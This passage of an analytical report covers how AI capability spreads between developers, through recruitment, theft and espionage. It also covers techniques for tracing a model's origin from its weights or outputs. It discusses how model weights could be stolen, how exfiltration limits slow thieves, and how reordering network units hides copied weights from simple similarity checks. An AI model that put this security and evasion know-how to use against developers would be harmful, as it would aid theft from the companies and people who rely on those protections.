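Most research on the subject uses patents, which name the inventor, usually name the employer, and cite earlier inventions. If a firm hires an inventor and then cites her old patents more often, it has probably learned something from her.

The main difficulty is that rising firms attract good people anyway. A firm moving into a new field will hire specialists in it, and would have used more of their ideas even if they had turned the job down. The people who move are also not typical. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of inventors' work affected how likely they were to leave for another firm.

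Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, addressed much of this problem by counting citations both before and after the move. They took 3,976 US patents from 1981 to 1990, each with a single inventor who later changed firms, and paired each with a patent from the same year and technology class whose inventor did not move. They counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent over 12 years. The table gives average citations per patent per year, which are small because they cover only one firm's citations to each patent.

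| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

After the move, the hiring firms cited the recruits' patents 6.5 times as often as the comparison patents. But they had already cited them 2.7 times as often before anyone moved, so much of the difference reflects which inventors they chose to hire. Singh and Agrawal therefore compared the changes, a method called difference-in-differences:

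(0.0396 − 0.0140) − (0.0061 − 0.0051) = 0.0246

The rate rose 176 percent from its earlier level of 0.0140. The preferred calculation, which also allows for lasting differences between patents, gives a rise of 202 percent.

The method assumes that citations to both groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had moved. But citations to the recruits' patents had begun to rise slightly in the two years before the move. Singh and Agrawal repeated the analysis with 2,543 closer pairs, matched on earlier citations and the inventor's experience, among other things. The early rise disappeared and the estimate hardly changed. They still do not claim to have proved causation, because a firm might have changed its research plans in a way that patent classes do not capture.

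Almost half of the increase came from the recruits, who kept using their own ideas. Inventors who had never worked with them accounted for only about a third. The recruits' share remained high for years, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to shrink as colleagues learned from them. This suggests that an AI developer may gain a capability from a good hire without the rest of the company learning much of it, and could lose it again if that person left.

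Song and colleagues found a similar pattern among 28 semiconductor engineers who had patented inventions in the United States and later in South Korea or Taiwan. Of the 572 citations in the engineers' later patents, 48 (8.39 percent) went to their former employers. The expected number was 20, because those employers held 3.49 percent of similar patents that the engineers had not cited. The engineers did not cite patents from the region where they had worked significantly more than expected, so they seem to have carried knowledge of a particular firm. But the test covers only the engineers' own patents, so it is weak evidence that their new colleagues learned anything.

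*Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), a companion paper by the same researchers, found that hiring transferred the most knowledge when the new employer was less tied to its own past research, when the recruit's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the recruit worked outside the firm's core fields. A leading Chinese developer with years of experience in pretraining might therefore gain little from another pretraining specialist, but a lot from someone who had built training tasks for long-running agents, if the developer had never built such tasks itself.

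None of these studies estimates how much time the recruits' knowledge saved the firms that hired them. A 202 percent rise in citations shows that those firms used the recruits' ideas more, but the ideas may have saved them weeks or years.

### How engineers helped Samsung catch up

Samsung's history gives a better idea of the time involved. In 1983 the company began making advanced memory chips and opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley to hire Korean engineers from firms such as IBM and Intel. Song and colleagues report that Korean firms paid some of these recruits three or four times as much as their own chief executives. Six months after announcing its entry into the market, Samsung had mastered the design and production of 64K chips. Its American and Japanese competitors had expected this to take more than three years. Ten months later it had its own design for a 256K chip, and in 1994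 it became the first company to develop a 256M chip.

Of Samsung's 36 development team leaders in 1989, 14 had worked abroad, another 14 had earned graduate degrees at American universities, and only eight had neither studied nor worked abroad. Engineers trained in Korea took over more of the senior posts once Samsung led the market.

Hiring was only one cause. Samsung also licensed its first chip designs from the American firm Micron, got help from equipment makers that wanted to prove their new machines, and spent 12.6 percent of its sales on research in 1987. Micron supplied designs but was very reluctant to share the know-how behind them, so the recruits and the licences probably made each other more valuable. Samsung reached technical leadership about 11 years after the first hires, which is far too late to credit to what any engineer remembered from a previous job.

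### What the data on AI jobs show

Studies of AI workers use online professional profiles instead of patents. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. They found that AI hiring had become more concentrated. The 10 percent of firms that hired the most took 55.8 percent of the AI workers who changed firms in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022.

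If the leading firms attract most of the people who move, hiring may widen their lead rather than help followers catch up. But the leading group changed quickly. In the United States, 72.6 percent of the firms at the centre of the AI network in one year were still there the next, compared with 90.5 percent in the network for other jobs. Firms that became more central tended to have a higher market value the following year, even after Li and colleagues accounted for the size of their AI workforce.

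These results are weak evidence about frontier developers. Li and colleagues identified AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions, so the American firms they found most central include Walmart and JPMorgan Chase. They kept only moves within the United States, within Europe or within Southeast Asia, which leaves out every move between the United States and China. Their data end in 2022, before most of the current competition over language models.

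Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, came closer to measuring what a hiring firm gains. They used more than 460 million job records to trace AI workers' moves among about 16,000 US companies, and estimated how much each company's productivity depended on the AI investments of the firms it hired from. The gains were two to three times as large as those from hiring ordinary IT workers. An earlier study they cite found that firms hiring IT workers captured 20 to 30 percent of the return that the previous employers earned on their own IT investment.

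The gains came mainly from recruits whose previous employers had few layers of management and experimented a lot. Wang and colleagues think such firms produce generalists who understand how a whole system fits together, whereas a specialist from a more rigid firm may know only one part. Because promising firms attract better people, they used, among other things, differences in how strictly US states enforce non-compete agreements. A change in enforcement affects how many people can move but has no obvious connection with a particular firm's prospects, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison. Still, the study measures the productivity of companies that mostly use AI rather than build it, and a company can become much more productive without getting any closer to building a frontier model.

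National talent trackers count researchers by country instead of by firm. The best known, MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The share with a first degree from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022, and the share working there rose from 11 to 28 percent. The share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent. China trains more of these researchers than it employs, but it keeps or attracts more of them than it used to. However, conference papers are becoming a worse guide to frontier work because the leading companies publish less of it.

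### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

DeepSeek is the best-documented Chinese case. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the researchers named on the company's first five main papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

| | Five papers, to early 2025 | Seven papers, to April 2026 |
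|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55 percent) | 145 (54 percent) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24 percent) | 80 (30 percent) |

Most of the American influence on the first group came through universities. Of the 49 authors with US affiliations, 31 had held them for only one year. The list of their American institutions includes dozens of universities and several hospitals, but only one author is listed at Google and none at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. If the list is roughly right, DeepSeek built R1 with almost no one who had published from a leading American AI company. That matches the profile of DeepSeek by Exovera (2025), a US research company, which wrote that DeepSeek may reject applicants with more than eight years of research experience because it thinks they have fixed ideas.

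Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than their reputation suggested, because the median author already had 249 citations. But some of those citations were probably to DeepSeek's own 2024 papers. The same problem affects the later figure of 681, as the update partly acknowledges.

OpenAlex sometimes makes mistakes when matching papers to people. Common names, abbreviations and different spellings make this difficult, as Zhao and Chen (2025) explain in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*. It can also confuse institutions. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes how its software linked a Japanese engineering company to an unrelated Chinese organisation with a similar name.

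Some of the DeepSeek results look like errors of this kind. Zegart and Johnston list the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he is known for studying at Zhejiang University and running a hedge fund in Hangzhou. They also say Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang stayed in the United States, but both co-wrote all five papers, and Exovera lists them among DeepSeek's core technical staff. When a catalogue merges two people with the same name, it usually adds affiliations, so the true share of authors who never left China may be higher than 54 percent.

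Other problems could make that share too high. Many people never publish from a place where they worked or did an internship. A researcher who trained at Microsoft's large laboratory in Beijing would probably count as having an entirely Chinese career, despite learning from an American company. And the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers have more foreign experience than the rest, since only ten have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

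Even so, the data are good evidence against the idea that DeepSeek succeeded by hiring people who brought methods from American frontier companies. China can evidently train enough people to build a model a few months behind the frontier. DeepSeek may still depend on foreign work, because its researchers can read American papers and use American models without leaving Hangzhou.

### Companies that hired from the leaders

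Each case below starts with the main arrivals or the company's founding. The table lists an early model for each that was competitive or close to it, and includes DeepSeek for comparison.

| Developer | Start | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | About 26 months |
| xAI | July 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 19 months |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | 17 months |
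| Meta | Summer 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | About 9 months |
| ByteDance | Early 2025 | Seed1.5-Thinking, April 2025 | About 2 months |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | 22 months |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 months |

Anthropic is the strongest example of capability moving with researchers, because its founders included several of the people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's research. By December 2021 Anthropic had published work on a 52-billion-parameter language model. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, so the 26 months in the table overstate the time it needed. Its first model to clearly rival OpenAI's best was Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, more than three years after the company's founding.

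The knowledge of Anthropic's founders must have helped, but they also had OpenAI's publicly available papers and raised about $700 million in their first 16 months. EleutherAI had the same papers but not the money or the people, and never built a full-sized model. Meta, which had the papers and the money, did the main training run for OPT-175B in about two months at the end of 2021, so most of its 23-month delay came before it seriously tried. The three cases suggest that money mattered at least as much as experience. It is also unclear what "without hiring" would mean for Anthropic, since its founders had invented much of what they took with them.

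xAI recruited its founding team from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Grok 3 was roughly level with the best models of its day, but xAI had by then built one of the largest AI data centres in the world, in Memphis. Those chips, along with its distillation of OpenAI's models, could explain much of its speed.

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, employed experienced people but had less computing power. Its model Inkling borrowed from DeepSeek and Moonshot, yet it was well behind the frontier and only came close to Kimi K2.5, which was about six months old by then. Hiring people who have worked at the frontier is therefore not enough to reach it, at least within a year and a half.

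Meta's hiring was the most expensive. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, it set up a laboratory under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Wang, Feng and Sun cite reported pay packages of $200 million to $500 million. They take Meta's layoffs of more than 600 people from its AI division that October as a sign that talented staff alone do not give a company a capability. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, brought Meta much closer to the leaders, although the company acknowledged that it still trailed in coding and long agent tasks.

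Nine months is quick, but Meta already had the chips, data and engineers to train very large models, and its capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the new team was also using open-weight models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in training. Llama 4 may also have been unusually weak for Meta, whose Llama 3.1 had come much closer to the frontier. If so, Meta would probably have improved somewhat even without the new hires.

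ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, presents the same timing problem. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher who had spent 17 years at Google, joined in early 2025 to lead basic research on its models. Two months later, ByteDance released Seed1.5-Thinking, a strong reasoning model. Wu arrived too late to have shaped more than the last stages of that work, and ByteDance already had a large team and one of the biggest supplies of chips in China. Judging his effect by timing alone would credit him with work mostly done before he arrived.

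Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google and Facebook. He helped invent Transformer-XL, a way for language models to handle longer texts, and Moonshot later became known for its work on the same subject. But he published Transformer-XL in 2019, so Moonshot's rivals could use it too. He brought back to China mostly general skill and research judgement, which he had acquired before the methods behind today's models existed.

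DeepSeek hired no one from the leaders and took 18 months, about as long as xAI and Thinking Machines took with such hires. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek inherited researchers and thousands of chips from Liang's hedge fund, and by 2023 it could learn from more published work than Anthropic could in 2021. Recruits from a frontier company might have saved it several months, but it caught up without them.

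## What have theft and espionage contributed?

Some knowledge leaves a company unlawfully, when an employee copies files or someone breaks in. Thieves are known to have taken research discussions, chip documents and training data from AI companies and their suppliers. No theft of a closed frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed, and there is no good evidence that a follower improved a language model with stolen material.

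### What a thief would gain

The value of a theft depends on what the thief takes and what the thief already has. The durations in the table are rough judgements.

| Stolen material | What a follower still needs | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chips to run the model | Until the follower's own models catch up, usually some months |
| Algorithmic secrets | Chips, data and engineers to apply them | Until others discover or publish the same method, often within a year |
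| Training data | A strong pretrained model and chips | Until the follower's model has mastered the tasks |
| Chip designs | An advanced chip factory | Possibly years, but only with such a factory |

Stolen weights give a follower the model's abilities immediately, but the advantage shrinks as the follower's own models improve. If a follower is six months behind, weights stolen on the day of a model's release would save it about six months, and weights stolen four months later would save it about two. Stealing a model before its release would save even more time. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public could use a similar model, so anyone who had stolen it on the first day of internal use would have gained those months as well.

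A follower could also use a stolen model as a teacher, training its next model on the stolen model's full output probabilities, which an API does not reveal. This could improve the next model and preserve part of the advantage after the stolen model was out of date.

Algorithmic secrets are worth whatever computing power and time they save. If the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 is worth

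log(1.2) ÷ log(12) = 0.073 years, or about 27 days.

Methods that together cut the compute needed to reach a given capability threefold would be worth about five months. Access to a leader's internal discussions over a year could therefore matter a lot, though a single secret may matter little.

Stolen training data is well suited to a follower because the follower's model is weaker than the leader's. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task once all its attempts succeed, so a leader eventually exhausts its tasks, but a weaker model can still learn from them. Chinese developers might benefit more from stolen data than American ones, since CNAS found that China has few companies selling expert-written data and tasks.

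Toner thinks stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to leading-edge factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Documents about linking thousands of chips into one system could be more useful, because a developer might adapt the ideas to chips it already owns. Poor software is one of the main obstacles to training on Chinese chips.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

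In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker had reached a forum where employees discussed their work, but not the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

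Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, treats this as a theft of algorithmic secrets. OpenAI was then about to release GPT-4, and its published report would omit the model's size and training method, so discussions of the model could have been valuable to a rival. There is no public evidence that any rival received them.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

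According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's computing infrastructure: its own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

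In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found no sign that Ding had meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, and wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Accounts that call Ding the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage, including Toner's testimony in April, are therefore out of date.

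Chhabria also found that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground. Ding's lawyers cited that finding when they asked for three months of home confinement (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to a year less one day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Restitution compensates the victim, so that sum does not indicate what the files would have been worth to a follower.

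In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's funds (Voice of America, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). It used a law aimed at foreigners who take part in, support or benefit from significant thefts of US trade secrets. Ding was by then appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions are consistent with the judge's finding, because a company can support a theft without producing anything from it.

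The material might have been very valuable to Huawei or Alibaba, which have the engineers and money to use it. As far as the trial showed, it went to a start-up that could not use it. So although Ding's case is good evidence that an employee could take thousands of pages from a leading AI company, it is very weak evidence that such thefts explain Chinese progress.

### Breaches at suppliers

Several frontier developers may buy data or services from the same supplier, so one successful attack can expose material from all of them. In spring 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American AI companies. Toner said much of the data could probably be used to train advanced models.

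At four bytes per token, four terabytes of plain text would be about a trillion tokens, or 50 times the fine-tuning set of the open model Olmo 3. Specialists could hardly have written that much, so most of the data is probably recordings, images, software and business records. The useful part could still be large. It might also show which skills Mercor's customers were paying to improve, which would help a rival decide what to work on.

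In October, criminals broke into Fireworks, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In a second incident that month, attackers reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider and obtained datasets and "other AI-related data" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, so its machines probably did not hold the weights of Claude or GPT.

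Investigators blamed the first Fireworks attack on a well-known group that steals for money. Such a group has a strong motive to sell the data, and a buyer could train on it secretly. There is no public evidence that a follower trained on the material from either company.

### Lawsuits over departing employees

AI companies have also sued over files that they say employees took to competitors. Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, sued Uber in 2017 because the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a company that Uber bought. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets but settled for shares worth about $245 million and agreed to let an independent expert examine its software. In 2019 Uber disclosed that the expert had made adverse findings about some of the software's functions, and that Uber might have to redesign them or pay for a licence.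 Few other cases have included an outside check of the recipient's technology.

The disputes over language models have produced much less evidence. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, which denied wanting its secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the thefts, or that the people it recruited from xAI used stolen secrets after they arrived.

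Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former Scale employee had taken more than 100 documents to Mercor. Mercor said it had no interest in the documents and offered to have them destroyed. Most of them concerned Scale's customers, so they might have helped Mercor win contracts without improving anyone's model.

These cases are all between American companies, so the alleged thefts, if they happened, would change the positions of firms within the United States but would not help China catch up. The cases are also a biased sample, because a company can use download records to sue over copied files but has little evidence to show a court if a recruit remembers the contents.

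### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of early December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest known cases are leaks of weaker models, such as Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The French developer Mistral also confirmed that Miqu, a model that appeared online in January 2024, was a compressed copy of one of its older models, leaked by a customer's employee. The accusations that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to reach Claude concern distillation, not theft of its weights.

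Benchmark results are also evidence against some kinds of theft. A follower that released stolen weights as its own would immediately match the stolen model's scores, but no Chinese model has been at the frontier on the ECI since 2023. Benchmark scores would not reveal a government that used a stolen model privately, for example to find software flaws, or a follower that used one to train its own models, since the gains could look much like the results of its own research.

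### Why known cases are a lower bound

The public learns of a theft only if the victim notices it and somebody discloses it. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the 2023 intrusion but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. A theft of research notes alone may never become known. A breach at Mercor or Fireworks is harder to keep secret because both hold other companies' data.

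Known thieves are probably less skilled than unknown ones. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Even so, Google did not confront Ding until December 2023, about 19 months after his first uploads. A professional intelligence service would try harder to avoid detection.

Criminal convictions are an even narrower measure. In July 2026 US prosecutors dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against the Chinese state-owned Pangang Group. A court had sentenced Walter Liew to 15 years in prison in 2014 for selling the group DuPont's method of making a white pigment. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the law firm Sidley, notes that a criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result. A count of convicted recipients would miss this case, although prosecutors had proved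 the theft.

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is therefore informative only if such a theft would probably have come to light. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent probability that some state has stolen a frontier model's weights. If the public had an 80 percent chance of learning about it by now, the silence lowers the probability to

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 8 percent.

If the chance of learning about it was only 20 percent, the result is

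(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26 percent.

In the second case, the silence hardly changes the analyst's view. The starting figure of 30 percent is only an illustration, and nobody outside the intelligence services has a good estimate of the chance of detection. The silence is compatible with the view of people who are sure that large thefts have taken place, but it is equally compatible with very little theft.

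### How well companies protect their models

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, is the most detailed public study of weight theft. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, software flaws and physical break-ins, and defines five levels of security by the attackers each could probably stop. A company at level 3 could withstand a criminal group of about ten professionals with several months and $1 million. Level 5 was meant to stop a state's highest-priority operations, with perhaps 1,000 people and $1 billion. RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time without government help.

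RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and testing defences with simulated attacks. Toner concluded from the study that frontier companies could make many improvements immediately, but that resisting sophisticated attackers would require large investments over a longer period.

Companies have since adopted some of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve certain access to the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weight file is large, slowing transfers gives defenders far more time to notice a theft. Copying two terabytes takes 2.3 days at 10 megabytes per second and 231 days at 100 kilobytes per second. Anthropic said the controls were not designed to stop state-level attackers or the most sophisticated insiders.

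Attackers have also become more capable. RAND's levels depend partly on how many skilled people an operation needs, and AI models can now do some of those people's work, such as turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so the net effect is unclear. But RAND's 2024 estimates of the people and money an attack requires are probably too high today.

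Limits on data transfer do little to protect algorithmic secrets. A sentence describing a training method takes only a few hundred bytes, and hundreds of employees may need to know the method. A company might therefore learn to protect its weights very well while a spy continued to read its research discussions.

### East Germany's industrial espionage

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measures the effect of a whole country's espionage in one unusually well-documented case. It covers the information that East German informants in the West supplied to the Stasi, the Ministry for State Security, between 1970 and 1989. The data come from the spies' own records, so they don't depend on the West having detected the espionage.

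Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper describes the method. A database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with its date, the code name of the source and keywords about its content. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign each item to one or more industries. They then calculated total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output that its workers and capital do not explain, much like the A in growth accounting for AI. In simplified form, they estimated

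change in the West-East productivity gap = β × information received earlier + other factors

The other factors included research activity in both countries and the initial gap. A negative β means the gap narrowed, or widened less, in industries that received more information.

The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to change anyway. To reduce this problem, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, before the later changes took place. They also used cases in which an informant suddenly stopped supplying information, probably for reasons that had little to do with the industry's prospects. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple calculation. They also tested whether East German espionage predicted the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed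 countries, which it should not have affected, and found no effect.

The published version estimates that, without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If the ratio was 40 percent, it would have been 34.7 percent. The working paper had estimated that the average productivity gap would have been about 195 percent instead of 189 percent, and described the effect as modest. Because the two estimates differ, the average effect is less certain than either alone suggests. The effect also varied widely between sectors. In electronics, the working paper estimated that the gap would have been 562 percent instead of 416 percent.

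In both versions, a relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit. The page count in Ding's case (14,000) is therefore a poor guide to value, as is the number of exchanges in a distillation campaign. The benefit was greatest in industries closest to the West German technological frontier. If AI works the same way, the strongest Chinese developers would gain more from a given secret than weaker ones, because they could put it to use sooner.

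The working paper found that espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research, as measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued that the programme failed because the secrecy of espionage conflicted with the openness that science needs. But Glitz and Meyersson think the productivity gains make the programme a success overall. A follower that relied on stolen methods could likewise progress faster now but be less able to invent later.

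East Germany is an imperfect guide to the size of the effect in AI. The study measured the productivity of whole industries over two decades, while AI followers are trying to close a gap of a few months. East German factories also had to apply most of what the Stasi collected before it had any effect. A stolen model works as soon as somebody runs it, so a single theft of weights could have a much faster effect than anything in the database.

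The other large difference, access to foreign technology, points the opposite way. East Germany could get little Western technology through trade, foreign investment or migration, and it relied more on espionage as Western export controls tightened. Chinese AI developers also face export controls, but they can read foreign papers, download foreign models and hire people who studied abroad. If they lost every stolen secret, they could use these sources to replace some of what they had lost, which East German engineers could seldom do.

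## Can a model's behaviour or weights reveal where it came from?

Court cases and account records reveal only the transfers that somebody noticed. But anyone can examine a released model, and researchers have developed tests for signs of its origin in its weights and answers. These tests are good at detecting copied weights but less reliable at identifying a teacher, a model whose outputs were used to train the released one.

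A model can be made from another model's weights or trained on its answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines a derived model as one made from an existing model's weights, for example by training them further or storing them at lower precision. A model trained from scratch on Claude's answers is not derived from Claude in this sense, because it contains none of Claude's weights.

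### Comparing weights and activations

Pretraining starts from random numbers, so two developers who train the same design on the same data end up with different weights. Fine-tuning usually changes existing weights only slightly. An analyst who has both models' weights can treat them as two long lists of numbers, a and b, and calculate their cosine similarity:

cos = Σ a_i b_i ÷ √(Σ a_i² × Σ b_i²)

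Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated random lists of n numbers typically score about 1/√n above or below zero, which is 0.001 for a million weights. If fine-tuning shifts the weights by 5 percent of their overall size in a random direction, the score is still 0.999. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports that such comparisons can also recover the family tree of a group of fine-tuned models.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the units in each layer, together with their connections. The model gives the same answers, but the lists no longer line up. REEF, a method from 2025, avoids this problem by comparing activations, the signals inside a network as it reads a text. The analyst gives both models the same texts and records how similar each model's activations are for every pair of texts. This produces two tables, K and L. After centring them on zero, the analyst calculates

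similarity = Σ K_ij L_ij ÷ √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

Reordering the units does not change this score, and REEF found that it also survived fine-tuning and the removal of many weights. However, the analyst needs access to the internals of both models, so Anthropic could compare Claude with any open-weight Chinese model, but outsiders could not.

Cruder statistics can mislead. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The group compared how much the weights varied within each layer, not the weights themselves, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied the accusation. Critics pointed out that the statistic was also high for pairs of models with no known connection, so without a false positive rate the correlation was weak evidence of copying.

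A company can also test for copied weights through a rival's API if it recorded the order of its own training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models retaining more from recent training examples than from earlier ones. The company checks whether the suspect model predicts the later examples better. Because developers shuffle their data, an unrelated model should show no such pattern. With 100,000 examples, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.003 between training order and how well the model predicts each example, so a correlation of 0.02 would be strong evidence. For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models tested, the probability of getting the result by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

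### Family resemblances in answers

Outsiders usually see only a model's answers. *TokenPrint* puts the same 250 knowledge questions to each model and compares the tokens to which each assigns the highest probability. It divides the number of tokens two lists share by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, so two lists of five tokens with three in common score 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this method narrows the search to a small family but does not reliably distinguish the exact parent from its close relatives. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) more cautiously reports a set of possible sources, with a statistical guarantee.

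*PhyloLM* (2025), by Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, borrows a measure from genetics to draw family trees of more than 100 models. It treats each prompt as a gene and each possible next token as a variant of that gene. If two models give a token probabilities P and Q, the distance between the models is

distance = −log(Σ PQ ÷ √(Σ P² × Σ Q²))

Software then groups the closest models into branches of a tree. It does this even for models whose origins a tree describes poorly, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling, which learned from several open-weight models and took much of its design from another.

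Shared errors can reveal more about a model's origin than shared correct answers, because a question may have one right answer and many wrong ones. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options will pick the same one a third of the time. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that models on one leaderboard agreed 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Common training data and misleading questions can produce these shared errors without any copying.

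A model's wording also changes with the prompt, the settings and later training, so *Stemma* (2026) instead gives models a fixed set of possible decisions and maps which inputs lead to which decision. Models derived from the same source often keep the same boundaries between decisions.

### Finding a distilled model's teacher

A student's answers may resemble a teacher's because the student learned from them or simply because both models are good at the task. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, separate the two by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and measure how well both versions predict them:

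score = prediction error of the earlier version − prediction error of the student

Suppose the student's error in predicting teacher A's answers fell from 1.10 to 0.80, and its error on teacher B's answers fell from 0.70 to 0.65. The student still predicts B's answers better, but A is the more likely teacher because its score, the drop in error, is 0.30, compared with 0.05 for B.

Rawat and colleagues distilled small models from three teachers and kept the 19 students that improved. Their method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for seven public models known to have learned from R1. But a real investigator also has to decide whether any candidate was the teacher, which requires a threshold. The threshold that worked best on the researchers' own students gave the right answer in 86 percent of those cases, but in only 54 percent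 of cases on the public models, barely better than chance.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, describe SCOUT, a test that needs only text. It replaces every word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five, such as article, noun, verb. It then calculates

Z = (student's distance from a candidate − other models' usual distance from it) ÷ spread of those distances

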